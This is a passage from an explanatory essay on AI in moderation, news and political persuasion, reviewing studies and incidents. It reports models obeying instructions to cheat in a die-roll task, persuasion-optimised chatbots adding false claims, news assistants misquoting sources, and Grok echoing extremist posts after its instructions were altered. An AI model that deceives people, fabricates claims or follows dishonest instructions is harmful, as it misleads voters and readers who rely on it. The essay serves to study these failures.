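Some of the labels are hard to defend. The "unsafe" examples include a remark about eating yellow snow as a child and a report of police firing tear gas while a crowd called for peace. A model that called either one safe lost marks. Because the test treats human labels as correct, it can measure how far models' decisions differ from people's, but not whose decisions are better.

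*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reports results on a harder task. Each test pairs two comments from the same Reddit discussion, one that broke a named community rule and one that didn't. The model has to say whether each comment breaks a rule and, if so, which one. Always answering "no rules broken" scores 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% when given only the comment and 57.7% with the most helpful context. Without context, it identified the correct rule for about 41% of the violations and cleared about 69% of the permitted comments.

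That is a poor result, but a person from outside the community might also struggle. In their main experiments, Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev, a model that takes written instructions but returns a choice or a probability instead of free text. In six large Reddit communities, Jev scored 52.7% with the written rules, and 65.1% when it was also given five similar cases that the community's moderators had already decided. The moderators' past decisions evidently contained information that the rules left out. An experienced volunteer would already know much of it, but a newly hired contractor with the same rules would not.

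Jev did much better at separating safe from unsafe posts on the social network Bluesky. Given similar past cases, it agreed with the human label 86.7% of the time, compared with 70% for calling every post safe. It was highly confident about 72% of the posts and correct on 94.3% of those. These figures imply that it was correct on about 67% of the rest. If a platform let Jev handle the posts it was highly confident about, human moderators would be left with the posts that were hardest for the model. Their error rate would probably rise even if they worked as well as before.

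Two further studies examine who is harmed by moderation mistakes. *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 paper by Hartmann and colleagues, audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. The services often treated the mere name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech. They missed hatred in coded language but flagged reclaimed slurs and posts that argued against hatred.

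People can make a similar mistake. In a 2024 paper in PNAS, Cinoo Lee and colleagues studied posts on a neighbourhood social network in which people described being targets of racism. Five widely used moderation algorithms disproportionately marked these posts for removal, and so did users. This counts against the assumption that a person will naturally distinguish describing racism from expressing it, but the users weren't professional moderators, so the result doesn't measure how trained reviewers behave. Rewording the platform's guidelines made people less likely to suppress such posts.

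### The same mistake everywhere

Even if people and a model make the same number of mistakes, the model's mistakes can do more harm. Imagine ten communities, each with a harmless phrase of its own that sounds threatening to outsiders. Each community publishes 100 posts containing its phrase. Human reviewers wrongly remove one post in ten, roughly at random, so each community loses about ten. A model classifies nine of the phrases correctly but always mistakes the tenth for a threat, so it removes all 100 posts from one community and none from the others.

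The human moderators and the model each make 100 mistakes in 1,000 posts. But if the phrase is a warning, the neighbours still see about 90 of the 100 warnings after human review and none after the model's. Under the model, the tenth community can no longer use its own words on the platform, and the other nine may not notice a problem.

Appeals help less too when the second decision repeats the first. Let e be the chance that a decision on a permitted post is wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between the first decision and the appeal. If ρ is 0, an error in the first decision makes an error in the second no more likely. If ρ is 1, the second decision always repeats the first. The chance that both are wrong is

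e² + ρe(1 − e).

With an error rate of 10%, and an appeal after every wrongful removal, the results for 1,000 permitted posts are as follows.

| Correlation between the decisions | Posts wrongly removed at first | Posts still down after appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

Human reviewers share a rulebook, a training course and often a culture, so a second reviewer may well misread a phrase the same way as the first. Models, meanwhile, are not perfectly consistent. Libert and colleagues found that rewording a scenario could reverse a model's choice, so two posts with the same meaning might get different decisions. The difference in correlation is therefore a matter of degree, and a platform could measure it by giving the same posts to several reviewers and to several runs of the model.

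Defenders of automation can reply that consistency is a form of fairness. If two shopkeepers post the same warning and only one has hers removed because she got a stricter reviewer, she has good reason to complain. Consistent decisions also help people learn what a platform permits. And a repeated mistake is easier to find and fix than a thousand different ones. Meta could have ended the removals of the Colombian cartoon by deleting one entry from its matching bank, whereas retraining thousands of contractors takes longer and leaves some with their old habits.

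This is a strong argument against leaving decisions to chance. But fairness requires treating posts alike when they are alike in the ways that matter. Although the model in the example treats every use of the tenth phrase identically, it treats the tenth community's warnings differently from the equally harmless warnings of the other nine. An easy fix is also an advantage only if someone notices the pattern and has the authority to act on it, which took far too long with the cartoon.

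## What goes wrong when models write, summarise or present the news?

Moderators decide what happens to other people's posts. A news organisation publishes in its own name, so its journalists also decide what to find out, what to leave out and how to word the rest. Many of these decisions are ethical, even in routine stories.

### The decisions in an ordinary story

Suppose a fire in a rented flat kills a 24-year-old man. A neighbour tells a local reporter that the man had been drinking and must have left a pan on the stove. Another tenant says the smoke alarms hadn't worked for months, which the landlord denies. The reporter gives these notes to an LLM and asks for a 300-word article.

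An editor would first ask whether to publish yet, since the man's mother may not have heard. A model could advise waiting, but its developers trained it to be helpful, so it will usually write the 300 words. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how four AI assistants answer questions about current affairs. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), found that the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. Most of the questions deserved an answer, so a low refusal rate isn't a fault in itself. But one BBC journalist complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when the right answer was "we don't know".

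Editors must also decide whom to name. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked ChatGPT about a prominent court case, it named a victim whom Norwegian outlets had generally left unnamed because the victim was young. The name was accurate, and a system built only to give full answers has no reason to leave it out.

Somebody then has to check the neighbour's claim about the drinking. A reporter can do this by ringing the fire service, but a model that has only the notes can't, though it can still make the claim read smoothly. Models can also replace accurate wording with plausible wording. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions", but in the BBC article it cited, she had called them "savage pay cuts". The phrases mean nearly the same thing, but readers expect quotation marks to contain the speaker's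 exact words.

Even if the man had been drinking, the editor might leave that out of the first report, because his family will read it and nobody yet knows whether the drinking mattered. Many archived news reports include such details, so a draft that mentions the drinking will look normal.

The editor's last decision is how much weight to give each side. If fire investigators find that the alarms had no batteries, the editor should still print the landlord's denial, because the landlord faces a serious accusation. But giving the denial as much weight as the finding would wrongly suggest that the matter was still open.

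### A poll about a woman's death

In October 2023, the news service Microsoft Start carried a Guardian article about a woman found dead at a school in Australia. Microsoft's software placed an AI-generated poll beside the article for readers to vote on what they thought had caused her death. Many readers assumed the Guardian was responsible for the poll, and one commenter quoted by Neowin wanted the paper to sack its reporter.

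Anna Bateson, chief executive of the Guardian Media Group, complained to Microsoft's president, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback* (2023). Microsoft told Axios that a poll "should not have appeared alongside an article of this nature". It switched off its automated polls on all news articles and began an investigation.

The poll contained no false statement, but inviting strangers to guess how the woman died was cruel to her family. A person reading the article would have seen that, and if the system had processed the article, it had all the facts it needed. The poll was therefore a failure of judgement, provided the system was free not to produce one. If Microsoft required a poll for every article, that rule was also at fault, though a thoughtful person following it could still have asked something harmless.

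Microsoft could have prevented this mistake with very little moral understanding, by blocking polls on any article containing words such as "died" or "killed". This would sometimes have blocked a harmless poll, such as one on an article about a television character, but nobody is much worse off without a poll. By the threshold formula for moderation, if running a cruel poll is 999 times as bad as wrongly withholding a harmless one, Microsoft should withhold a poll whenever the chance that it is cruel exceeds one in a thousand.

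### When the other side misleads

On 3 March 2025, the Los Angeles Times added an AI feature called Insights to its opinion pieces. It labels a column's politics from left to right, summarises the argument and presents opposing views. The paper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, had said publishing only one side creates an "echo chamber".

A day later the paper removed the feature from a column by Gustavo Arellano, according to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*. Arellano had written about the 100th anniversary of Anaheim, California, removing Ku Klux Klan members from its city council. Under the heading "different views on the topic", a note generated by Insights said that local histories occasionally describe the Klan of the 1920s as a product of "white Protestant culture" rather than "an explicitly hate-driven movement". Another note said that unnamed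 critics thought attention to the Klan's past distracted from Anaheim's identity as a diverse city.

Many news reports said the tool had defended the Klan. Hector Becerra, the paper's managing editor, denied this, and the full text partly supports him. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* explains that the reports left out the end of the sentence, which said the local histories were "minimizing its ideological threat". With those words included, the sentence criticises the histories more than it endorses them. Futurism also accepted that the notes' claims weren't exactly wrong.

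The main problem was the sentence's placement rather than its accuracy. A historian could put the same sentence in a chapter about how towns remember the Klan, and few readers would object. As a "different view" beneath a column against white supremacy, it suggests that reasonable people disagree about whether the Klan is hateful. The second note has the more ordinary fault of citing unnamed critics. An editor would have asked who they were and cut the line if nobody could name one.

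Journalists call this false balance, which means presenting two positions as if they had similar support when they don't. For years, many newspapers gave people who denied that humans were warming the climate about as much room as the scientists who had shown it. Every quotation in an article could be accurate and the article could still mislead readers. The evidence showed which position on climate was better supported. The Klan case depends more on a moral judgement about whether a violent racist movement should get a defence at all.

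The paper's decision to attach opposing views to opinion pieces caused part of the trouble, since some columns have no opposing view worth printing. But Insights also applied the rule badly. A good editor bound by the same rule could have found a real disagreement, such as how Anaheim's schools should teach this history.

The feature did better with a column by Matt K. Lewis, a conservative, that attacked the Trump administration's policies on deportation and spending cuts. Lewis said he liked the feature and called its counterpoints "very fair", according to Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025). He was amused that it had labelled him "center-left". Voters disagree about immigration, and a reader of Lewis's column may well want to know what the other side thinks.

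An automatic counterpoint therefore works only if somebody has first decided that the question is open. If an editor treats too many questions as settled, the result will be the echo chamber that Soon-Shiong wanted to avoid. But a tool that treats every question as open will eventually produce an argument in the Klan's favour.

### A false alert and ten invented books

In December 2024, Apple launched a feature in the UK that uses AI to combine several phone notifications into a short summary. Within days, it combined three alerts from the BBC's news app into one that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", as 9to5Mac reported. Mangione, whom police had arrested over the murder of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment. In January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news apps.

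This was a recognition failure, so better moral reasoning about the supposed fact would not have helped. But ethics does affect how carefully to check. A careful editor double-checks any sentence that reports a death or accuses a named person, because a mistake there does far more damage than a wrong football score. Apple could have built the same caution into its feature by showing the original alert whenever it mentioned a death.

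In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Only five existed, according to WORLD's *Newspapers publish AI-generated recommendations of fake books*. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had used AI to produce the book list and hadn't checked it. Fortune (2025) reported that he called this "a really stupid error on my part" and that King Features, which supplied the supplement, fired him.

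The model made the factual errors, but people were responsible for the ethical failure. Buscaglia submitted the list knowing that readers would rely on it and that he hadn't checked it. Even a model that reasoned well about honesty could have produced the same ten titles if it had no way to tell real books from plausible fake ones.

A very small check would have been enough. With ten fake titles out of 15, an editor who looked up one at random had a two-thirds chance of finding a fake. The chance that three random titles would all be real is

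(5/15) × (4/14) × (3/13) ≈ 2.2%,

so three searches would have exposed the list about 98% of the time.

AI-written opinion is harder to catch than an invented book, because looking up a title exposes the book, but no similar search can show whether a column's named author worked out its argument. Pacifici (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, reports an analysis by the news site Semafor of guest columns in The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and The New York Times. The analysis found that people still wrote the vast majority, but that AI-generated text had begun to appear before a Journal column caused a controversy in August 2026.

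### Why nobody caught the mistakes

In three of these four cases, no journalist had the chance to review the text before readers saw it. The Los Angeles Times told readers that its staff did not review the Insights notes before publication. Apple's software wrote its summary after the BBC had sent the alerts, so no BBC editor could see it first. Microsoft's polls appeared automatically, and Neowin notes that the company had replaced its news editors with algorithms in 2020.

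Several people could have checked the book list, but each relied on someone else. Buscaglia relied on the model, King Features relied on Buscaglia, who hadn't disclosed his use of AI, and the Sun-Times relied on King Features. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, the marketing chief of the paper's owner said that nobody there had reviewed the section and that the company historically hadn't reviewed inserts it bought. Buscaglia defended the paper in an email quoted in WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*: "They trust that the content they purchase is accurate and I betrayed that trust."

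Newspapers have reasons for such trust. They have bought crosswords, comics and features from syndicates for over a century, and checking everything twice would remove much of the saving. But the arrangement depended on the effort it took to make things up. A writer who had to find 15 books saved little effort by inventing ten of them. With AI, a writer can produce the list in seconds, and checking it takes longer.

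The supplement also didn't tell readers that it came from outside the newsroom. Melissa Bell, chief executive of the company that owns the Sun-Times, admitted that this was unacceptable, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem*.

Incentives make the problem worse, because a technology company that loses little when its summaries are wrong has less reason to pay for checks than the publisher whose name appears on them. The readers who complained about the poll blamed the Guardian, although only Microsoft could remove it. The Guardian had already asked Microsoft not to apply experimental AI to its journalism. The EBU and BBC cite a survey in which 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

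### How often AI assistants misreport the news

The study by the EBU and BBC gives some idea of how common such mistakes are. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each prompt included an instruction to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible.

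Journalists marked 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one. For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues or significant issues. An accuracy issue, for example, was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some sort in 81%.

| Share of answers with a significant issue (%) | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All |
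|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 37 | 36 | 30 | 76 | 45 |
| Sourcing | 15 | 24 | 15 | 72 | 31 |
| Factual accuracy, apart from quotations | 18 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| Missing context | 23 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Opinions added to the broadcaster's reporting | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 6 |

The last row covers only answers that used or mentioned the broadcaster's content. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had significant errors in the wording or attribution. When these are counted with other factual errors, 20% of all answers had significant accuracy problems.

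EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the press release for the study, puts the 45% in its headline. That overstates the result, because an answer with no links counted as having a significant sourcing issue even if everything in it was true. Gemini also raises the average considerably, since the figure across the other three assistants is about 34%. Gemini had the lowest rate of factual errors, excluding errors in quotations, so its 76% mostly reflects claims that readers couldn't trace to a supporting source.

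The last three rows are the most relevant to moral judgement. Between 14% and about 26% of answers had a significant issue of at least one of these types, depending on how much the categories overlap. Even this range probably exaggerates the role of judgement, since an assistant may leave out context only because its search didn't find it. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that Copilot's high figure for missing context came from its short answers.

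In some of the examples, the system had the relevant facts but failed to weigh them. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that, of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. According to its source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT's answer took both numbers from the source but left out the 29, so it implied a proportion of 11% when the true figure was 86%.

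Unlike the Klan note, other answers gave only one side. Copilot used an article about a radio debate on China's exports but reported only one of the two speakers' views. It also presented as fact the White House's explanation of how it had calculated its tariffs, which several economists had rejected.

Results also varied by topic. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant issues in 48% of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and 40% of those about whether Orbán was a dictator, but only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The first two questions call for judgement, but the figure was also high, at 47%, for a factual question about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, where the main difficulty was that the toll kept changing.

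These results have several limitations. On the same 30 questions, the share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% for one broadcaster to 67% for another. Differences in language and in how strictly answers were marked may each explain part of this gap. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since they compete with the assistants for readers and want regulators to give their own work more prominence. Nobody marked human-written news by the same method, so we can't tell from this study whether a hurried journalist summarising the same sources would have done better.

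The assistants had also improved. The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024, and between the two rounds the share of answers in the BBC's sample with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. The share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The comparison uses only 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second, and some questions differed between rounds. All the products have changed since mid-2025, so the percentages describe older systems than people use today.

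### What automation does well, and what journalists do badly

Much of the AI used in newsrooms never leads to an embarrassing headline. Reporters use it to transcribe interviews, roughly translate foreign documents and search thousands of leaked pages for a name. In these uses, unlike in the failures, the reporter has the recording or document and can check the relevant part before quoting it. If a search misses a page, the reporter may still miss a story, but that won't put a false claim in the paper.

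Simple software also writes some news reliably. The Associated Press has automated many of its reports on company earnings since 2014, which allowed it to cover far more companies than its reporters could. The software puts figures from a database into sentences people wrote, so it can't invent a quotation. Such software can still publish a wrong figure. In 2017, the Los Angeles Times's earthquake program reported a large earthquake off Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925, because the US Geological Survey had sent out a mistaken alert. The designers of these systems made the ethical choices beforehand, and routine reports on earnings and earthquakes require few new ones.

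Human journalists have done things far worse than the poll. After a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium fatally injured 97 Liverpool supporters in 1989, The Sun printed false claims that fans had robbed the dying. The News of the World hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered 13-year-old, while her family was still searching for her. The people responsible could understand grief, but competition for readers gave them a reason to ignore it.

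Coverage of Insights contains a milder example. Reporters who accused the tool of softening the Klan's history got a better headline by cutting the words that made its sentence less soft. So people's ability to reason morally doesn't guarantee careful news. A model has no career to advance or rival to beat, although the company that deploys it may have similar motives.

### Editing a report of a suicide

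Reporting on suicide is a good test of what written rules can do, because newsrooms have unusually detailed rules for it. Research has linked sensational coverage to further deaths, and the World Health Organization and charities such as Samaritans publish guidelines for journalists. The guidelines advise against describing the method, naming the place, blaming a single cause or making the death seem like a solution, and ask journalists to say where readers can find help.

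Suppose a 15-year-old girl has died. Her family has confirmed in a short statement that she took her own life, and has asked for privacy. A reporter gives an LLM this statement, a police press release and some posts by her classmates, and asks for a story but doesn't mention any guidelines. An editor then reviews a poor but believable draft.

| In the draft | What the editor does | Why |
|---|---|---|
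| Headline: "Bullied schoolgirl takes her own life after exam misery" | Changes it to "School offers support after death of pupil, 15" | The draft sensationalises the death and gives it a simple cause. |
| "She committed suicide on Tuesday" | Writes that she died on Tuesday and that her family said she had taken her own life | "Committed" recalls the time when suicide was a crime. |
| A sentence giving the method and the place | Deletes it | Vulnerable readers may imitate what they read. |
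| "Relentless bullying drove her to it, classmates said" | Takes it out and asks a reporter to investigate | It is a rumour, and other pupils will know whom it accuses. |
| "She's finally at peace," from a friend aged 14 | Deletes it | It presents death as a relief and quotes a child who hasn't agreed. |
| A photograph from her Instagram page | Leaves it out unless the family agrees | The family asked for privacy. |
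| "She is the third pupil in the county to die this way this year" | Holds it back for now | It may reveal a serious problem or only a coincidence. |
| No information about help | Adds a helpline | A reader may need it tonight. |

If the reporter had included the guidelines in the prompt, a current model would probably have made most of these changes itself. The rules on wording, method and helplines are explicit and take little judgement to apply. A model might even apply them more consistently than a tired editor.

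The line about the county needs more thought. If such deaths average 1.5 a year there, chance alone would produce three or more in about one year in five. Three deaths are therefore weak evidence that anything has changed, and printing the line could frighten parents or suggest to unhappy teenagers that others are making the same choice. But if all three pupils had been waiting for the same mental health service, the public would need to know. A model can do the arithmetic and might suggest asking about the service, but someone would then have to find out whether the pupils had been waiting for it.

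The bullying is harder still to handle. The draft treats it as the single cause of the girl's death, so a model that follows the guidelines strictly may remove every mention of it. If the school had ignored six complaints from her parents, leaving out the bullying would protect the school at the expense of its other pupils. The editor could ask the parents whether they want the complaints made public, give the school a chance to reply, and then report the complaints and how the school responded to them, without claiming that they explain her death. The complaints aren't in any of the documents in the prompt, so the model can't take them into account until a reporter has spoken to the family.

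## What happens when models write political messages or talk to voters?

A political message can be one-sided without being unethical, because campaigns hire speechwriters to take sides. A reporter who secretly favours one candidate, by contrast, breaks the rules of the job. Whether a political message is ethical depends on how the writer tries to persuade people.

Suppose a state legislator voted for a budget that ordered a review of small maternity wards. The ward in her district is still open, but her opponent's campaign wants a leaflet saying she voted to close it.

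### What a speechwriter might refuse to do

A conscientious speechwriter would reject that sentence because it is false, and might instead offer "She voted for a review that puts our maternity ward at risk", which is slanted but true. Out of respect for voters' judgement, the writer would give reasons they can check, and might object to sending a frightening version to women whose shopping habits suggest they are pregnant. The writer would turn down some jobs entirely, such as composing fifty letters to the local paper from mothers who don't exist. Human writers have done all of these things for money, so not everyone in the job meets this standard.

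A model without moral reasoning needs other safeguards. Its developer trains it to decline certain requests, the campaign can add written instructions, and staff can check the output. These safeguards depend on the people who maintain them, and a campaign that downloads and retrains an open model may make it less likely to refuse the requests its developer trained it to decline.

Whether anyone checks the output depends on the use. If staff ask a model to draft the leaflet, somebody can read it before it is printed. If the model exchanges text messages with voters, usually nobody at the campaign reads its replies before they are sent. In a covert influence operation, the model writes as people who don't exist, which deceives voters about who is speaking to them even if every statement about the maternity ward is accurate.

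### How far a conversation moves people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

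Some participants instead read a 200-word message that a model had written, which is closer to the leaflet. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading its message did, and talking to GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more. These figures imply shifts of about seven points from reading and ten from talking. A campaign can't judge its drafts by how much people like them. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) points out that a message can please readers without changing their attitudes.

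In the UK experiments, giving a model information about the participant added less than half a point on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade voters by tailoring messages to them. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, so the advantage of conversation may depend on how researchers set it up.

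Telling the model to offer facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The plain instruction did better than moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's preferences between candidates, which is a harder task. Two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In a Nature commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect at about two to three points on a 100-point scale. They estimate that political advertising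 shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

The chatbots' effects varied by candidate and contest. According to *The Doctor Will See You Now*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, while the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters by 1.51. Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* puts the shift at around ten points for opposition voters in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. The effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had probably already heard nearly every argument about Trump, so a chatbot had less to add.

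### Competing with champion debaters

These results don't show whether a model persuades better than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly on ten UK policy issues. The 56 elite debaters in the study had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other persuaders included canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

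| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost to it. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its lead and did no better than the coached debaters.

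The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well. This suggests that the AI is more persuasive mainly because it supplies more information, not because it understands the listener better.

Giving reasons and evidence is usually the respectful way to persuade someone, but a typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, or one about every 23 seconds, and hardly anyone could check them that fast. A speechwriter who cared about voters' judgement might make three good points and give voters time to think. Participants were also poor at spotting errors. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

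In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. People can therefore act on what an AI tells them, at least when the cost is small and the cause is popular.

Most of the change in opinion didn't last.

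| Subject of the conversation | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| UK policies, with GPT-4o (2025) | About 10 points | 36–42% after a month |
| US presidential candidates (2025) | 2–3 points | About a third after a month |
| UK policies, with newer models (2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

The human persuaders' effect had fallen to 0.4 points by the last follow-up, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers offered the donation participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. Fading matters less to a campaign that contacts voters in the final week, because the effect only has to last until they vote.

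### How falsehood arises without a liar

In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and about 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

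Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the persuasiveness of two open models by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The method also made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

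If the opponent's campaign uses such a system to text voters about the maternity ward, there may be only five or six relevant facts about the legislator's vote. A model instructed to supply plenty of information soon uses these up, and might then add a plausible claim, such as that the review recommended cutting 40 beds. The reward model gives this draft a high score because specific claims have changed people's minds before. Nothing in the process checks whether any review recommended this. Voters could therefore receive a false claim that nobody requested, since the campaign asked for facts and the engineers asked for persuasion.

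The experiments suggest that the falsehoods are a by-product of the demand for many claims. In one version, when researchers explicitly told a model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, says, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

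The researchers also estimated what would happen if a campaign combined all the most persuasive settings. A conversation would contain 22.1 checkable claims instead of the average 5.6, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16.0%. A voter would therefore get more accurate claims (about 15.5 instead of 4.7) as well as more inaccurate ones (about 6.6 instead of 0.9).

Training the open models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by almost five percentage points without making them less persuasive, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness isn't inevitable. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion, and some models were more accurate than the human persuaders. A campaign could probably replace false claims with true ones, if it has them, without losing much persuasiveness. A campaign that knows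 its model may make false claims and doesn't check for them is at fault even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone.

Chatbots may also make more errors when they support one side. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when supporting right-leaning candidates, despite instructions to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that imbalances in the models' knowledge may be responsible. If so, one campaign could get less accurate messages than its rival even if both told the same model to stick to facts.

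### Who refuses an instruction to cheat

Campaigns do sometimes want a model to write a lie. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines how readily people ask a machine to cheat and how readily it complies.

In the main task, participants privately observed ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning from one US cent for a one to six cents for a six, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to tell a machine which number to report for each roll, about 75% gave honest rules. When they chose examples to train the machine on, about half chose honest ones. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

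The dial let people get a lie without asking for one. Telling a model to "make the strongest possible case" works similarly, because a campaign manager can give that instruction in good conscience and not ask how the model carried it out.

The researchers then asked people to write instructions in ordinary language, and gave those instructions to human and machine agents. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted, so refusing cost them money. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports how often each group obeyed an instruction to cheat as much as possible.

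| Task | Human agents who obeyed | GPT-4's rate of obeying |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross | 26% | 61% |

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also obeyed most such instructions in both tasks when they had no extra guardrails. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, helped more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. A morally competent agent wouldn't need to be told that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. This is also a problem for developers, because they can't write a separate ban for every possible lie.

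These rates may not hold in politics. The human agents were strangers doing a small online job, whereas speechwriters often believe in their candidate and may be more willing to distort the truth. The models are several generations old, and developers may have trained newer ones to treat political lies more strictly than lies about die rolls. Few campaign managers explicitly ask for cheating. The effect of vague goals probably does carry over, because it comes from the people giving the instructions and not from any particular model.

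A human writer who refuses to write a leaflet also lets the manager know that somebody objects, and may warn colleagues or a reporter. A model that replaces ten writers may refuse too, but the manager can reword the request in private until the model complies.

### Grok and the people who write its instructions

The instructions can also come from the company that runs the chatbot. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone, whom it didn't name, had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

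In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks after xAI had told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been active for about 16 hours. The company said the update included instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people, and that these had led Grok to echo extremist posts.

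Both episodes involved failures of judgement in the model. A press officer ordered to mention South Africa in an answer about baseball would at least ask why, and one told to be blunt and match the tone of the conversation would not conclude that she should praise Hitler. The May episode was also a process failure, because a single change went live without the required review.

The July instructions don't seem to have called for antisemitism, and the company withdrew them once the results were public. A subtler political slant might have lasted much longer. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, the companies supplying those models could still influence the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

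### The experiment on Reddit

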